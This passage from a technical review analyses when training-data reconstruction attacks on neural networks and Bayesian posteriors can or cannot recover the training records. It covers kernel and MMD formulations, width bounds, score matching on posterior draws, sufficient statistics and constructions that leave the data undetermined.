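For other activation functions, extra layers may not help. With tanh and no biases, f(θ; −x) = −f(θ; x) at any depth, so φ(−x) = −φ(x). If the output starts at zero, a photograph labelled 1 and its negative labelled −1 have the same effect on the parameters. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) quotes a standard result for smooth activation functions of this type, which guarantees that the equations for the weights have a unique solution if no two training records are multiples of each other. This condition applies to the training set, and an attacker's candidates may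 not satisfy it.

Restricting the records to the sphere removes a similar ambiguity. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so φ(2x) = 2φ(x), and an image with weight α is indistinguishable from one twice as bright with weight α/2. Loo and colleagues still got good reconstructions without normalising the images, using networks with biases.

Very deep networks have a different problem. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that, for ReLU networks with biases, the suitably scaled kernel approaches one that gives every pair of different records the same similarity as depth increases. This limiting kernel still separates all finite datasets, but a candidate one pixel away from a training record scores no better than random noise, so the loss cannot guide the search.

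### A guarantee for networks of finite width

Tansley and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by studying a random-feature model, in which training changes only the last layer. Its output is

f(θ; x) = (1/√p) Σ θᵣ s(vᵣ·x + bᵣ),

where s is the activation function. The p weight vectors vᵣ and biases bᵣ are random and stay fixed, and θ starts at zero. The gradient φ(x) then has the entries s(vᵣ·x + bᵣ)/√p, which do not depend on θ, so the gradients before and after training are identical. The records lie on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of entries in a record.

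Let kₚ be the kernel of the model with p units and k∞ its limit. Assume that s never exceeds M in size and that its slope never exceeds L, as with tanh, where both are 1. Tansley and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − q, the two kernels differ by at most ε at every pair of points on the sphere, provided that

p ≥ (8M⁴(2d + 1)/ε²) · [ ln((4d + 2)/q) + (2d/(2d + 1)) · ln(6LM/(√d·ε)) ].

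A mild upper limit on q also applies. For a fixed pair of points, kₚ is an average of p independent bounded terms, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it is far from its expected value. The proof applies this to every pair from a finite grid of points on the sphere and uses the bound on the slope to cover the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which is why the width depends on d.

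The lemma requires far more units to cover all pairs, which allows for an attacker who chooses candidates after seeing the network. With tanh, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, about 740 units are enough for one fixed pair, but the lemma requires about 61 million for all pairs of 32 × 32 pixel colour images (d = 3,072).

Theorem 3.1 turns the lemma into a statement about reconstruction. It makes these assumptions:

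- The training records are at least Δ apart.
- Every training weight satisfies |αᵢ| ≥ c for some c > 0.
- Training has converged exactly, and the attacker has found candidates with a loss of exactly zero.
- The activation function is bounded, has a bounded slope and is not a polynomial.

If p is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − q every training record has a candidate closer than Δ.

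The proof first moves from the finite kernel kₚ to the infinite kernel k∞. The loss, which is the squared MMD under kₚ, is zero. Replacing kₚ with k∞ changes the squared MMD by at most εA², where A is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, both the training records' and the attacker's. The MMD under k∞ is therefore at most √ε·A.

MMD's other form, as a largest difference in means, then turns this number into a statement about places. For every function g in the Hilbert space of k∞, it gives

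|Σ αᵢg(xᵢ) − Σ wⱼg(zⱼ)| ≤ √ε · A · ‖g‖.

Suppose that no candidate lies within Δ of some training record. Take a bump that equals 1 at that record and 0 beyond distance Δ. Since k∞ is universal, some g in the space is within c/(4A) of the bump everywhere. For the bump, the left side equals the size of the record's weight, which is at least c. But if ε is small enough, the inequality limits the left side to c/2 for g, and replacing g with the bump adds at most c/4. The left side for the bump is then at most 3c/4, a contradiction, so some candidate must lie within Δ of the record.

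### How wide the network must be

The theorem's condition on the width is

p ≥ 128·C²M⁴(2d + 1)(A/c)⁴ · [ ln((4d + 2)/q) + (2d/(2d + 1)) · ln(24·C·L·M·A²/(√d·c²)) ],

where C is the largest ‖g‖² that the bumps require.

The quantity A includes the attacker's own weights, so the condition can be checked only after someone has built, trained and attacked a network of width p. An attack that returns huge weights has no guarantee. An attacker could reduce this problem by capping the total size of the weights in advance. A solution with zero loss still exists as long as the cap is at least the total size of the true weights.

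Tansley and colleagues describe C as a constant that depends on Δ, but give no formula for it. It also depends on A and c, because g has to match the bump to within c/(4A). C grows as the records get closer together or more numerous, because closer records require narrower bumps and more records require a better match. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the space contains only very smooth functions, and the norm needed to approximate a narrow bump may be very large.

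The theorem establishes that some finite width is enough, but the width it requires is impractical even with the most favourable values. Since g is close to 1 at its record, C·M² cannot be much below 1. For 100 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels whose weights all have the same size, and an attacker who has found exactly those weights (so A = 200c), the theorem requires about 3 × 10¹⁶ units with tanh and q = 0.05. In experiments, attacks of this kind needed only about one last-layer weight per pixel value, or about 300,000 for these images. The bound grows at least as fast as N⁴d, while the experiments suggest growth proportional to Nd.

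If the accuracy Δ equals the distance between the two closest training records, a single candidate halfway between them is within Δ of both, so the conclusion holds even though the attacker has only a blend of the two. Setting Δ to at most half that distance prevents this, because no candidate can then match two records, but it makes C larger.

The theorem does not cover the experiments that accompany it, because they use ReLU, which is unbounded, in networks without biases. Without biases, matching the last layer of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network again cannot distinguish balanced records from their opposites. Tansley and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using as many candidates as there were records. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) proves that with biases the ReLU kernel has positive weight at every frequency on the sphere, so universality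 is not an obstacle to extending the theorem. Only the bound on the kernel error would need a new proof, which probably exists because a ReLU unit rarely takes very large values.

The records in many datasets vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. Tansley and colleagues' Corollary 4.1 covers records that lie in a subspace of dimension r, and replaces d by r in the condition on the width. This holds because a random normal weight vector has the same distribution in every direction. Its projection onto the subspace is also a random normal vector, so the model behaves exactly like one with r-dimensional inputs. Since 100 images span at most 100 dimensions, the factor 2d + 1 falls from 6,145 to at most 201.

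The corollary assumes that the attacker knows the subspace and searches only inside it. In their experiments, Tansley and colleagues estimate the subspace from the change in the first layer's weights. But that layer never changes in the random-feature model, so the attacker would have to learn the subspace in some other way.

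## Recoverable features of Bayesian posteriors and trained parameters

The proofs for very wide networks rely on a kernel that separates any two finite datasets. Most models have far fewer features, and an attacker can recover only those sums over the training records that their features capture. Wynne identifies these sums, first for Bayesian models, which earlier reconstruction work had not covered, and then for a single released set of parameters.

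### Posteriors and the draws that statisticians publish

A Bayesian model starts from a prior π₀(θ), a probability distribution over the parameters that its developer chooses before seeing the data. The likelihood l(θ, x) is the probability, or probability density, of record x under parameters θ. Training replaces the prior with the posterior,

π_X(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) · l(θ, x₁) · … · l(θ, x_N),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The factor makes the total probability one. Computing it takes an integral over all possible parameters, which is rarely feasible, so statisticians use algorithms that draw random parameters from the posterior without it. Some of them publish the draws. An open database called posteriordb, for instance, holds Bayesian models together with draws from their posteriors. Wynne's attacker has T such draws, θ₁ to θ_T, and knows the prior and the likelihood.

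The attacker's weighted candidates define a posterior too:

π_Q(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) · l(θ, z₁)^(w₁) · … · l(θ, z_M)^(w_M).

The attack searches for candidate records and weights whose posterior matches the real one. A candidate with weight 2 counts as two copies of the same record.

### Fisher divergence and score matching

Comparing the two posteriors directly would require both unknown factors. Gradients avoid them, because the logarithm turns a constant factor into an added constant, whose gradient is zero. Statisticians call ∇ log π(θ) the score of π. The Fisher divergence is half the average squared distance between two scores,

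FD(π_X, π_Q) = ½ · E‖∇ log π_X(θ) − ∇ log π_Q(θ)‖²,

where the average is over parameters θ drawn from π_X.

The attacker can compute the second score from the candidates, but the first depends on the unknown records. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, showed how to avoid computing the first score when fitting a model whose normalising constant cannot be computed. Wynne applies this method with the posterior draws in place of the data and the candidate records in place of the model's parameters.

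The trick is easiest to see with one parameter. Let s(θ) be the score of π_X and g(θ) the score of π_Q. Expanding the square gives

½E[s²] − E[s·g] + ½E[g²].

The first term does not depend on the candidates, so the search can ignore it. For the middle term, s is the derivative of log π_X, which is π_X′/π_X, and therefore

E[s·g] = ∫ π_X · s · g dθ = ∫ π_X′ · g dθ = −∫ π_X · g′ dθ = −E[g′].

The third step is integration by parts, and it requires π_X · g to vanish at both ends of the parameter's range. The result is

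FD = E[g′] + ½E[g²] + constant.

Only the candidates' score remains, and the attacker can estimate both averages from the draws. The attacker never learns the constant, so they can use the formula to rank two sets of candidates but not to judge whether the better one is any good.

With d parameters, g′ becomes a sum of d second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Sliced Score Matching* (Song, Garg and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation by comparing the scores only along random directions. Wynne uses this version and proves that its average equals the full Fisher divergence when the directions come from a standard normal distribution.

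Hyvärinen also proved that the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, provided that their densities are positive everywhere. A perfect attack therefore finds data with the same posterior as the training set, but these data may not be the training records.

### The Fisher divergence as an MMD

The logarithm of the posterior is a sum of the log-prior, the log-likelihoods of the records and a constant. The prior is the same for both posteriors, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

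∇ log π_X(θ) − ∇ log π_Q(θ) = Σ ∇ log l(θ, xₙ) − Σ wₘ∇ log l(θ, zₘ).

Now let the feature vector of a record be the whole function φ(x) = ∇_θ log l(θ, x), with one gradient for every possible θ. The right-hand side is then the difference between the mean embeddings of the training set and of the candidates. To turn it into a distance, define the inner product of two such functions as the average of u(θ)·v(θ) over θ drawn from the posterior. Mathematicians call the resulting Hilbert space L²(π_X). The average squared length of the difference is the squared MMD in this space, so

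FD(π_X, π_Q) = ½ MMD²(P, Q), with k(x, x′) = E[∇ log l(θ, x) · ∇ log l(θ, x′)].

This is Wynne's Theorem 3.4. Loo and colleagues had used MMD only as a step in a proof, but here it describes what an attack on any model with a smooth likelihood can recover. With T draws, one can picture φ(x) as one long vector, made by concatenating the gradients at θ₁, θ₂ and so on and dividing by √T.

If the MMD is zero, the two datasets have the same posterior, so no attack on draws from that posterior can tell the datasets apart better than chance.

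### Estimating a mean

Suppose the records are single numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean θ, and the prior for θ is a standard normal. The gradient of the log-likelihood is x − θ. With S for the sum of the training records, W for the attacker's total weight and V for the weighted sum of the candidates, the two embeddings are the functions

S − Nθ and V − Wθ.

They agree at every θ only if W = N and V = S. The attacker can recover only the number of records and their sum.

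The posterior is a normal distribution with mean S/(N + 1) and variance 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of training values and S is their sum. For the training set {1, 2, 6}, the mean is 2.25 and the variance is 0.25, so an attacker can calculate N = 1/0.25 − 1 = 3 and S = 2.25/0.25 = 9. The sets {3, 3, 3} and {0, 0, 9} have the same posterior, so the attacker cannot tell from the posterior alone which of the three sets was used.

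Score matching does the same calculation here, since Hyvärinen shows that for a normal distribution it returns exactly the mean and variance of the sample. The variance of T independent draws has a relative error of about √(2/T), so with 1,000 draws and 434 records the attacker's estimate of N is typically off by about 20. Reducing the error to one record takes nearly 400,000 draws.

The example also shows what the posterior's weighting does. If μ is the posterior mean, averaging the squared difference between the two embeddings gives

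MMD² = (S − V − (N − W)μ)² + (N − W)²/(N + 1).

If an attacker has the right count but a sum that is off by 1, the squared MMD is 1. If the attacker's only mistake is to leave out a record at μ, the squared MMD is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.002 for 434 records. The count affects only the slope of the score in θ, and a narrow posterior covers too small a range of θ for that slope to matter much. The likelihood thus determines the features, and the posterior weights them, as the constant c weights x² in the feature map (x, cx²).

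### Regression

Wynne's next example predicts a number y from an input x with the curve θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x², plus normal noise of variance 1. Write ψ(x) = (1, x, x²) for the terms of the curve. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

yψ(x) − ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀθ,

where ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ is the 3 × 3 table of products of the terms. If the embeddings of two datasets agree at every θ, they agree at θ = 0, which means that the sums of y, xy and x²y match. The tables must then match too. Their entries are the powers of x from 0 to 4, so the attacker recovers N and the sums of x, x², x³ and x⁴. The curve stops at x², but the posterior gives away sums up to the fourth power because the gradient multiplies the terms together.

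These eight sums are a small fraction of the information in a large dataset, but they can determine a small one completely. For example, the training sets {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(1, 1), (2, 2)} have the same least-squares line. Suppose the owner of the first releases the posterior of a straight-line model instead of the line. The attacker learns that there are two records, that Σx = 1, Σx² = 1, Σy = 1 and Σxy = 1, and that every record has weight one. Two numbers with sum 1 and sum of squares 1 must be 0 and 1, and the other two sums then give the outputs 0 and 1, so the posterior determines both records. For the second dataset Σx is 3, so the posterior also distinguishes the two datasets.

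### The experiment with test scores

Wynne tried the attack on a model from posteriordb that predicts the cognitive test scores of three- and four-year-old children from their mothers' IQ scores. The training set has N = 434 pairs. The model is a straight line with normal noise, and its unknown parameters are the intercept, the slope and the size of the noise, σ. The gradient with respect to σ contains the squared error of each prediction, so the sum of the squared test scores is also recoverable. If s is a mother's IQ and y is her child's score, the theory predicts that an attacker can recover N, Σs, Σs², Σy, Σy² and Σsy.

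The attack used 1,000 posterior draws and between 50 and 1,600 candidate pairs. The candidate IQs started as random numbers around zero, far from any realistic IQ, and the weights all started at one. The search adjusted IQs, scores and weights together. The total weight converged to 434, and the weighted means and variances of the candidates' IQs and test scores converged to those of the real families. Wynne gives no plot for Σsy, the sum that reflects the relationship between IQ and test score.

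The statistics match only when the weights go into the averages. The candidate pairs themselves need not resemble any real mother and child.

The experiment confirms the theorem, but an attacker would not need the theorem for the model tested. The prior on the line's intercept and slope is flat, so for a given σ their posterior is a normal distribution centred on the least-squares line, with covariance σ² times the inverse of the matrix containing N, Σs and Σs². An attacker can subtract the average from each draw, divide by that draw's σ, and invert the covariance of the results to recover the matrix. Score matching would be more useful for models without such formulas, but Wynne did not test one.

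The harm is also modest. Wynne suggests that the statistics could be used to guess other information, such as the ages of the children or mothers, but the mean IQ of 434 women reveals little about any one of them. The danger is greater if the owner adds one family and releases a new posterior, because the differences between the old and new sums are then that family's data. Sampling error would hide so small a change in 1,000 draws, but it could be recovered from exact posteriors. Wynne proposes defences that add noise to the recoverable sums before fitting the model.

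### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is called sufficient for a Bayesian model if the posterior depends on the data only through that statistic. In these examples, N and S are sufficient for the unknown mean, and the eight sums are sufficient for the curve.

If the posterior is positive everywhere and the gradients are continuous, an MMD of zero between two datasets means that the gradients of their log-likelihoods agree at every θ. The log-likelihoods then differ only by a constant, so the datasets have the same posterior under any prior. Conversely, datasets with the same sufficient statistics have an MMD of zero. The features that an attacker can recover are therefore the minimal sufficient statistics.

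In some models no short list of sums is sufficient. Logistic regression gives an input vector x the label 1 with probability p(θ·x), where p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the label 0 otherwise. The gradient for a record is (y − p(θ·x))x, and the training set's embedding is

Σ yₙxₙ − Σ p(θ·xₙ)xₙ.

The first sum is a fixed vector. The second adds one S-shaped curve per record, and curves for different inputs cannot cancel if every input vector includes an entry fixed at 1, as is usual. The exact posterior therefore determines every input vector in the training set, however large the set is.

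The posterior's weighting protects most of this information in practice. With N records, a posterior is typically about 1/√N wide, and the S-shaped curves are almost straight over such a narrow range. A difference between datasets that appears only in the curvature adds roughly 1/N as much to the squared MMD as one that appears in the slope. With thousands of records and a realistic number of draws, an attacker would probably learn little beyond the posterior's centre and spread.

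### Pseudocoresets

Bayesian statisticians solve nearly the same problem for a different reason. Drawing from a posterior is slow when the dataset is large, so they look for a small weighted dataset, a coreset, with almost the same posterior. *Bayesian Pseudocoresets* (Manousakas et al., 2020) allows the points in the coreset to be synthetic. In the model with an unknown mean, one synthetic record at the average of the data, with weight N, reproduces the posterior exactly. For a coreset of real records in this model, Manousakas et al. prove a lower bound on the error that grows with the number of entries in each record.

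Wynne points out that the maker of a coreset starts with the data and wants a smaller set, while an attacker has the posterior and wants to recover the data. The 50 candidates that matched 434 families are in effect a pseudocoreset. An attack that returns a pseudocoreset has recovered the sufficient statistics without recovering any record.

Synthetic points are not necessarily safe to publish, because a pseudocoreset that reproduces the posterior exactly reveals the same sums as the posterior. Manousakas and colleagues therefore also give a differentially private version, which limits each real record's influence on the search and adds noise.

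Earlier work on coresets used related distances. *Scalable Gaussian Process Inference with Finite-data Mean and Variance Guarantees* (2018) mentions coresets by Trevor Campbell and Tamara Broderick that minimised a Fisher-type distance and estimated posterior means and variances accurately. Wynne's *Bayes Hilbert Spaces for Posterior Approximation* (2023) linked coresets to MMD. Its feature vector is the log-likelihood of a record minus the average of that log-likelihood over a chosen distribution of parameters. Subtracting the average removes constants, as taking the gradient does in the later theorem. According to *On Divergence Measures for Bayesian Pseudocoresets* (2022), several other distances between posteriors also work well in practice. The Fisher divergence suits an attacker because it requires neither the training data nor the constant factors.

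### One released set of parameters

Most models are not Bayesian, and their owners release a single θ*. Wynne treats this as a posterior with all its probability at θ*, and replaces the log-likelihood with the training loss l. The feature vector shrinks from a function to one gradient, φ(x) = ∇l(θ*, x), and

MMD(P, Q) = ‖Σ ∇l(θ*, xₙ) − Σ wₘ∇l(θ*, zₘ)‖, with k(x, x′) = ∇l(θ*, x) · ∇l(θ*, x′).

This is Theorem 4.3, and its proof is one line because the two sums are the mean embeddings. A regulariser in the training loss, which is a penalty that depends only on the parameters, cancels as the prior did. The Fisher kernel, which Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler introduced in 1998 for classification, also compares records by their gradients at one θ, but with a different inner product.

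The kernel now has only as many features as the model has parameters, so it cannot be characteristic when the data are numbers or images. Wynne suggests rating a model's vulnerability by how close its kernel is to being characteristic. For a single θ*, this rating would have to account for the size of the training set, because a finite list of features can separate small datasets but not large ones.

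Wynne treats the weights as part of the answer, whereas earlier attacks discarded them. The weights are much less informative when only a single θ* is available. If the model has one output f, the gradient of the loss is ℓ′ · ∇f(θ*; z), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and only the product of ℓ′ and the weight enters the sum. Under the squared loss, a candidate with weight 1 and an error of 0.2 is therefore indistinguishable from one with weight 2 and an error of 0.1. A posterior can separate the two because the error changes with θ while the weight does not.

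### A training set with a zero embedding

The attack requires the training set's embedding, Σ∇l(θ*, xₙ). Wynne assumes that training has reached a stationary point, and proposes to minimise the gradient of the full objective on the candidates. Wynne does not discuss a difficulty that arises without a regulariser. The training records' gradients then cancel at the stationary point, so the training set's embedding is zero. The attacker can match it perfectly by setting every weight to zero, which amounts to submitting no data.

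Other wrong answers fit equally well. Doubling or halving all the true weights leaves the weighted sum of gradients at zero, so the attacker cannot recover the number of records. If the model fits every record exactly under the squared loss, each record has zero error and therefore zero gradient. The same is true of any input that the attacker labels with the model's own output, so these inputs fit too. Forbidding zero weights would exclude the empty answer but none of these.

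A regulariser changes the target. With weight decay of strength c, the stationary-point equation becomes

Σ ∇l(θ*, xₙ) = −cθ*.

The attacker knows the right-hand side if c is public, and zero weights no longer match it unless θ* is zero. Buzaglo and colleagues used this equation as the basis for their attack on models trained with weight decay.

Even with a nonzero target, the attacker cannot recover some features. Suppose we estimate the mean of {1, 2, 6} by minimising ½Σ(θ − xₙ)² + ½θ², which has weight decay with c = 1. The minimum is at θ* = 9/4 = 2.25, the same as the mean of the posterior above. The attacker's equation is V − 2.25W = 2.25, which a single candidate at 4.5 with weight 1 satisfies, as do the true data. The posterior's variance gave the attacker a second equation, from which they could work out N, but they cannot work out N from θ* alone.

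An attacker who knows the starting parameters can also try to match the change Δθ, as Loo and colleagues do. This target is nonzero whenever training moved the parameters, even if the final gradient is zero. Haim and colleagues' 2022 attack matches θ itself, which is also a nonzero target. Wynne calls the stationary-point objective very similar to those of earlier attacks, which is accurate only when there is a regulariser.

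This distinction helps explain some experimental results. Buzaglo and colleagues argue that, without weight decay, the parameters may be far from the weighted sum that the attack assumes even when the gradient is tiny, because a classifier's direction may take extremely long to settle. With weight decay, a small gradient is enough for the parameters to approximately equal that sum. Even then, the equation may not determine the training data. According to *Data Reconstruction* (2026), the conditions under which equations of this type determine the training records are still not fully understood.

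### Why larger training sets are harder to reconstruct

Wynne offers an explanation for why attacks work less well as the training set grows. The training set's embedding gets longer as N increases, so an attacker whose initial weights have a very different total starts further from it. Wynne gives the squared length of the embedding as the single sum Σk(xₙ, xₙ), but this omits the products of different vectors. The correct formula is the double sum Σk(xₙ, xₙ′) over all pairs of records, as in Wynne's own 2023 paper.

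The unknown-mean model shows the difference. Let the records have d entries each, with a standard normal prior for the mean. The embedding is S − Nθ, and the posterior has mean μ = S/(N + 1) and variance 1/(N + 1) in each entry. Since S − Nμ = μ, the average squared length is

|μ|² + N²d/(N + 1).

For {1, 2, 6} this is 5.06 + 2.25 = 7.31. The set {3, 3, 3} has the same embedding, so it gives the same value. The single sum is 16.44 for the first set and 2.44 for the second, so it cannot be the length of the embedding they share.

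Wynne's conclusion still holds for this model after the correction, because the term N²d/(N + 1) grows almost in proportion to N. If the records have variance 1, the single sum grows at about the same rate. This growth affects how far the search has to move, but not which features it can recover. In the test-score experiment, the total weight converged to 434 from starting values between 50 and 1,600.

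The explanation does not hold for a single θ*, although Wynne applies it there. At a stationary point the double sum is the squared length of −cθ*, and without a regulariser it is zero for every N. As support, Wynne cites the drop in recovery that Buzaglo and colleagues found between 10 and 500 training images. Under the squared loss, hidden layers wider than 50 units were enough to recover all of the smaller set, but even 1,000 units were not enough for the larger one.

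Part of the reason may be that more records add unknowns without adding equations. Five hundred 32 × 32 colour images have about 1.5 million pixel values (the unknowns), and the widest of these networks had about 4.1 million parameters (one equation each). Ten images and a network of width 50 give 31,000 unknowns and 156,000 equations, a higher ratio of equations to unknowns. The larger problem still has more equations than unknowns, so either many of the equations must be nearly redundant or the search must fail to find the solution. Wynne leaves the exact trade-off between model size and training set size as an open problem.

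## Why a zero discrepancy can leave the training set undetermined

A released model has a finite number of features, so some pairs of different datasets have the same mean embedding. But such pairs may exist only among datasets with more points than the training set and the attacker's candidates contain. Whether a model determines its training set therefore depends on the number of records and candidates as well as on the features.

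### Moments of numbers on a line

Suppose the records are single numbers, and the training set P and the attacker's Q each consist of N weighted points. If the features are the powers 1, x, x², …, x^{2N−1}, the embeddings contain moments 0 to 2N − 1, and matching embeddings mean that P = Q. P and Q have at most 2N distinct points between them, and each matching moment gives one linear equation in the weights of P − Q at those points. The coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, whose columns are linearly independent when the points are distinct, so every weight in P − Q must be zero.

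The 2N equations match the 2N unknowns, since each of the N points has a position and a weight. One can even solve for them directly, by a method that *Reconstruction of Planar Domains from Partial Integral Measurements* (2012) traces to de Prony in 1795. Take the training set {1, 1, 3}, which has a weight of 2 at 1 and a weight of 1 at 3. Its first four moments are 3, 5, 11 and 29. If x² + bx + c is zero at both points, its weighted sum over the records is zero, and so is the weighted sum of x times it:

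11 + 5b + 3c = 0 and 29 + 11b + 5c = 0.

This gives b = −4 and c = 3, so the points are 1 and 3. The first two moments then determine the weights.

The method fails if the attacker allows a third candidate. Weights of 4/7, 12/5 and 1/35 at the points 0, 2 and 7 produce the same four moments, and none of these points is in the training set. P − Q now has weights at five points, and four equations are not enough to force all five to be zero.

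Knowing the signs of the weights can make up for not knowing N. In *Exact Reconstruction using Beurling Minimal Extrapolation*, De Castro and Gamboa (2011) point out that no finite number of moments determines a measure among all signed measures, but prove that 2s + 1 moments determine a measure that has s points and no negative weights. In the example, s is 2, so one more moment is enough. The polynomial (x − 1)²(x − 3)² has degree 4, so moments 0 to 4 determine its weighted sum, which is zero for the training set. The polynomial is positive everywhere except at 1 and 3, so a candidate with positive weights can match that zero only if all its points are at 1 or 3. The 2022 attack on classifiers requires non-negative weights, but Loo and colleagues let the weights take either sign.

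### Random neurons as features

In the random-feature model, where training changes only the last layer, each feature is a neuron s(v·x + b) with random v and b. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) prove in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs via a Finite Witness Theorem* that, for almost every choice of v and b, 2N(d + 1) + 1 such neurons are enough to distinguish any two weighted datasets of at most N records with d entries each. The activation function s must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and it must not be a polynomial. Tanh meets both conditions. At least N(d + 1) features are necessary, which is again the number of unknowns.

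For 100 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels and 100 candidates, this takes 614,601 neurons. With 200 candidates, N in the formula is 200 and the number doubles. Tansley and colleagues' theorem required about 3 × 10¹⁶ neurons for the same images, but its method extends to losses slightly above zero, while the method here does not. To see why, take two copies of a number x and move them to x − t and x + t. To first order the changes in the features cancel, so the embedding moves by only about t²φ″(x). Halving t divides the MMD by four, so two datasets can be visibly different while their MMD is too small to distinguish from rounding error. Amir and colleagues prove that every feature map that is differentiable somewhere has this weakness.

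With ReLU, the change in the embedding is often exactly zero. ReLU neurons divide the input space into regions. Within a region, each neuron is either on or off, so every feature is a linear function plus a constant. For example, the neurons max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1) give {0.5, 0.5} and {0.4, 0.6} the same embedding. Amir and colleagues prove that no finite number of ReLU neurons can separate all pairs of datasets, even when each dataset has only two records. Loo and colleagues' theorem for infinitely wide ReLU networks avoids this problem because the regions shrink to nothing as the width grows.

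### One parameter for every unknown

Iurada and colleagues propose a law based on the same kind of counting. A model can usually fit N labels once it has more than N parameters, but N records with d entries each contain dN unknown numbers, so an attacker should need a model with about p = dN parameters to recover them.

Their main theorem covers the random-feature model without biases and makes these assumptions:

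- The records are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and have length √d.
- The number of records grows at most in proportion to d, and p grows faster than dN·log²d.
- The activation function is smooth and not linear, and meets some conditions on its expansion in polynomials.
- The attacker has exactly N candidates of length √d, and the feature vector of every training record is a weighted sum of the candidates' feature vectors.

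With probability approaching one as d grows, the distance from every candidate to its nearest training record is then a vanishing fraction of √d.

The proof has to rule out candidates that blend several records. It first shows that each candidate's feature vector is, in turn, a weighted sum of the records' feature vectors, which requires the candidate's similarities to all the records to form a vector of length 1. In many dimensions, random records are nearly perpendicular, so a candidate halfway between two of them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With linear features, the similarities are the cosines themselves, which give a length of 1, so blends fit perfectly. Without the linear part of the features, similarity depends on the third and higher powers of the cosine. The cubes of 0.71 are 0.35 each, which give a length of only 0.5, and higher powers give even less. The length can then reach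 1 only if one cosine is close to 1 or −1, and the conditions on the activation function rule out −1.

The theorem leaves open whether two candidates could be near the same record while no candidate is near another record. Iurada and colleagues rule this out for N = 2, but the number of cases in their proof grows too quickly for larger N. The last assumption is also stronger than a loss of zero. An attacker knows the trained parameters, which are one weighted sum of the records' feature vectors, and a loss of zero only means that the candidates can reproduce that sum.

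To test whether this matters, they ran the attack on models of many sizes until the loss was zero. They then measured how much of each training record's feature vector lay outside the span of the candidates' feature vectors. For models with more than N parameters, this remainder stayed large until the number of parameters p was about dN, then dropped sharply along with the reconstruction error. Below that threshold, the attack had therefore found datasets that were perfectly consistent with the parameters but were not the training data.

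The threshold also appeared at about dN in synthetic data with several values of d and N, and when the logistic loss replaced the squared loss. At p = 10dN, the attack recovered 20 images of 64 × 64 pixels. With too many candidates, the attack still returned the full training set plus some duplicates, but with too few it produced overlapping images. Most of these experiments used ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. ReLU's regions are probably too small at these widths for the ambiguity above to be visible.

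Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can recover a whole training set when p is far below dN, because the parameters would have too few bits to store it. Such a model may still reveal some records, particularly unusual ones.

### Linear, quadratic and cubic networks

Counting parameters is not enough if many of them carry the same information. *Data Reconstruction* works this out for networks of the form

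f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)^α + … + a_m(w_m·x)^α,

where m is the width, trained as classifiers until they satisfy the margin equation, θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ).

If α = 1, the gradient with respect to aⱼ is wⱼ·x and the gradient with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx. Both are linear in x, so the equation depends on the records only through the vector Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, which has d entries however wide the network is. If α = 2, the equation depends on the records only through the matrix Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, whose entries are weighted sums of products of two record entries. In general, every feature of such a network is a linear combination of products of α record entries, so the network cannot distinguish datasets that the polynomial kernel (x·x′)^α does not distinguish.

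A table of pairwise products does not determine the records. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with weight one, have the same table as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), or any other rotation of the pair. Products of three entries distinguish these two pairs, since the cubes of the first entries sum to 1 for the first pair and −0.296 for the second.

*Data Reconstruction* proves that for α ≥ 3 the margin equation determines all the records with nonzero weight, under two conditions. The records must have length 1 and be linearly independent, and the m × m matrix with entries (w_p·w_q)^{α−1} must have the highest rank that any width can give. For α = 3 that rank is d(d + 1)/2, so the network needs at least that many neurons, which is about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images.

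The proof first uses the margin equation, wⱼ = αaⱼF(wⱼ), where F(w) = Σ λᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·w)^{α−1}xᵢ, to find the value of F at one point for each neuron. F is a polynomial, and the rank condition ensures that there are enough points to determine it, which also determines all the sums of products of α entries. The proof then uses these sums to compute two tables of the form Σ cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, with the same records but different weights cᵢ. Each table alone is ambiguous in the same way as the rotated pairs, but only one set of directions fits both.

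Together, the two conditions can hold only if exactly d training records lie on the margin. By the margin equation, every wⱼ is a weighted sum of these records, so the matrix can reach the required rank only if the records span all d directions, which takes at least d of them. Because the records are also linearly independent, there cannot be more than d. On CIFAR-10, the theorem would apply only to a network with exactly 3,072 photographs on the margin. When there are fewer, the margin equation has other solutions.

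### Exact solutions far from the data

*No Prior, No Leakage* constructs such solutions for classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that satisfy the margin equation. Suppose some direction h is perpendicular to every training record. Each wⱼ is a weighted sum of records, so it is also perpendicular to h, and adding a multiple of h to an input changes no neuron. Now replace a record x, which has weight λ, by the two candidates

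x + t·h and x − t·h, each with weight λ/2.

The gradients with respect to the biases and output weights are the same as before. The gradient with respect to wⱼ contains the input, but the +t·h and −t·h terms cancel. The reconstruction loss is therefore still zero for every t, so the candidates can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The network gives both candidates the same output as x, so even an attacker who knew the margin could not rule them out.

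Whenever there are fewer records than entries in each record, some direction is perpendicular to every record. The 500 CIFAR-10 photographs in the standard experiments, for example, span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions. For MNIST digits, any pixel that is black in every image provides such a direction.

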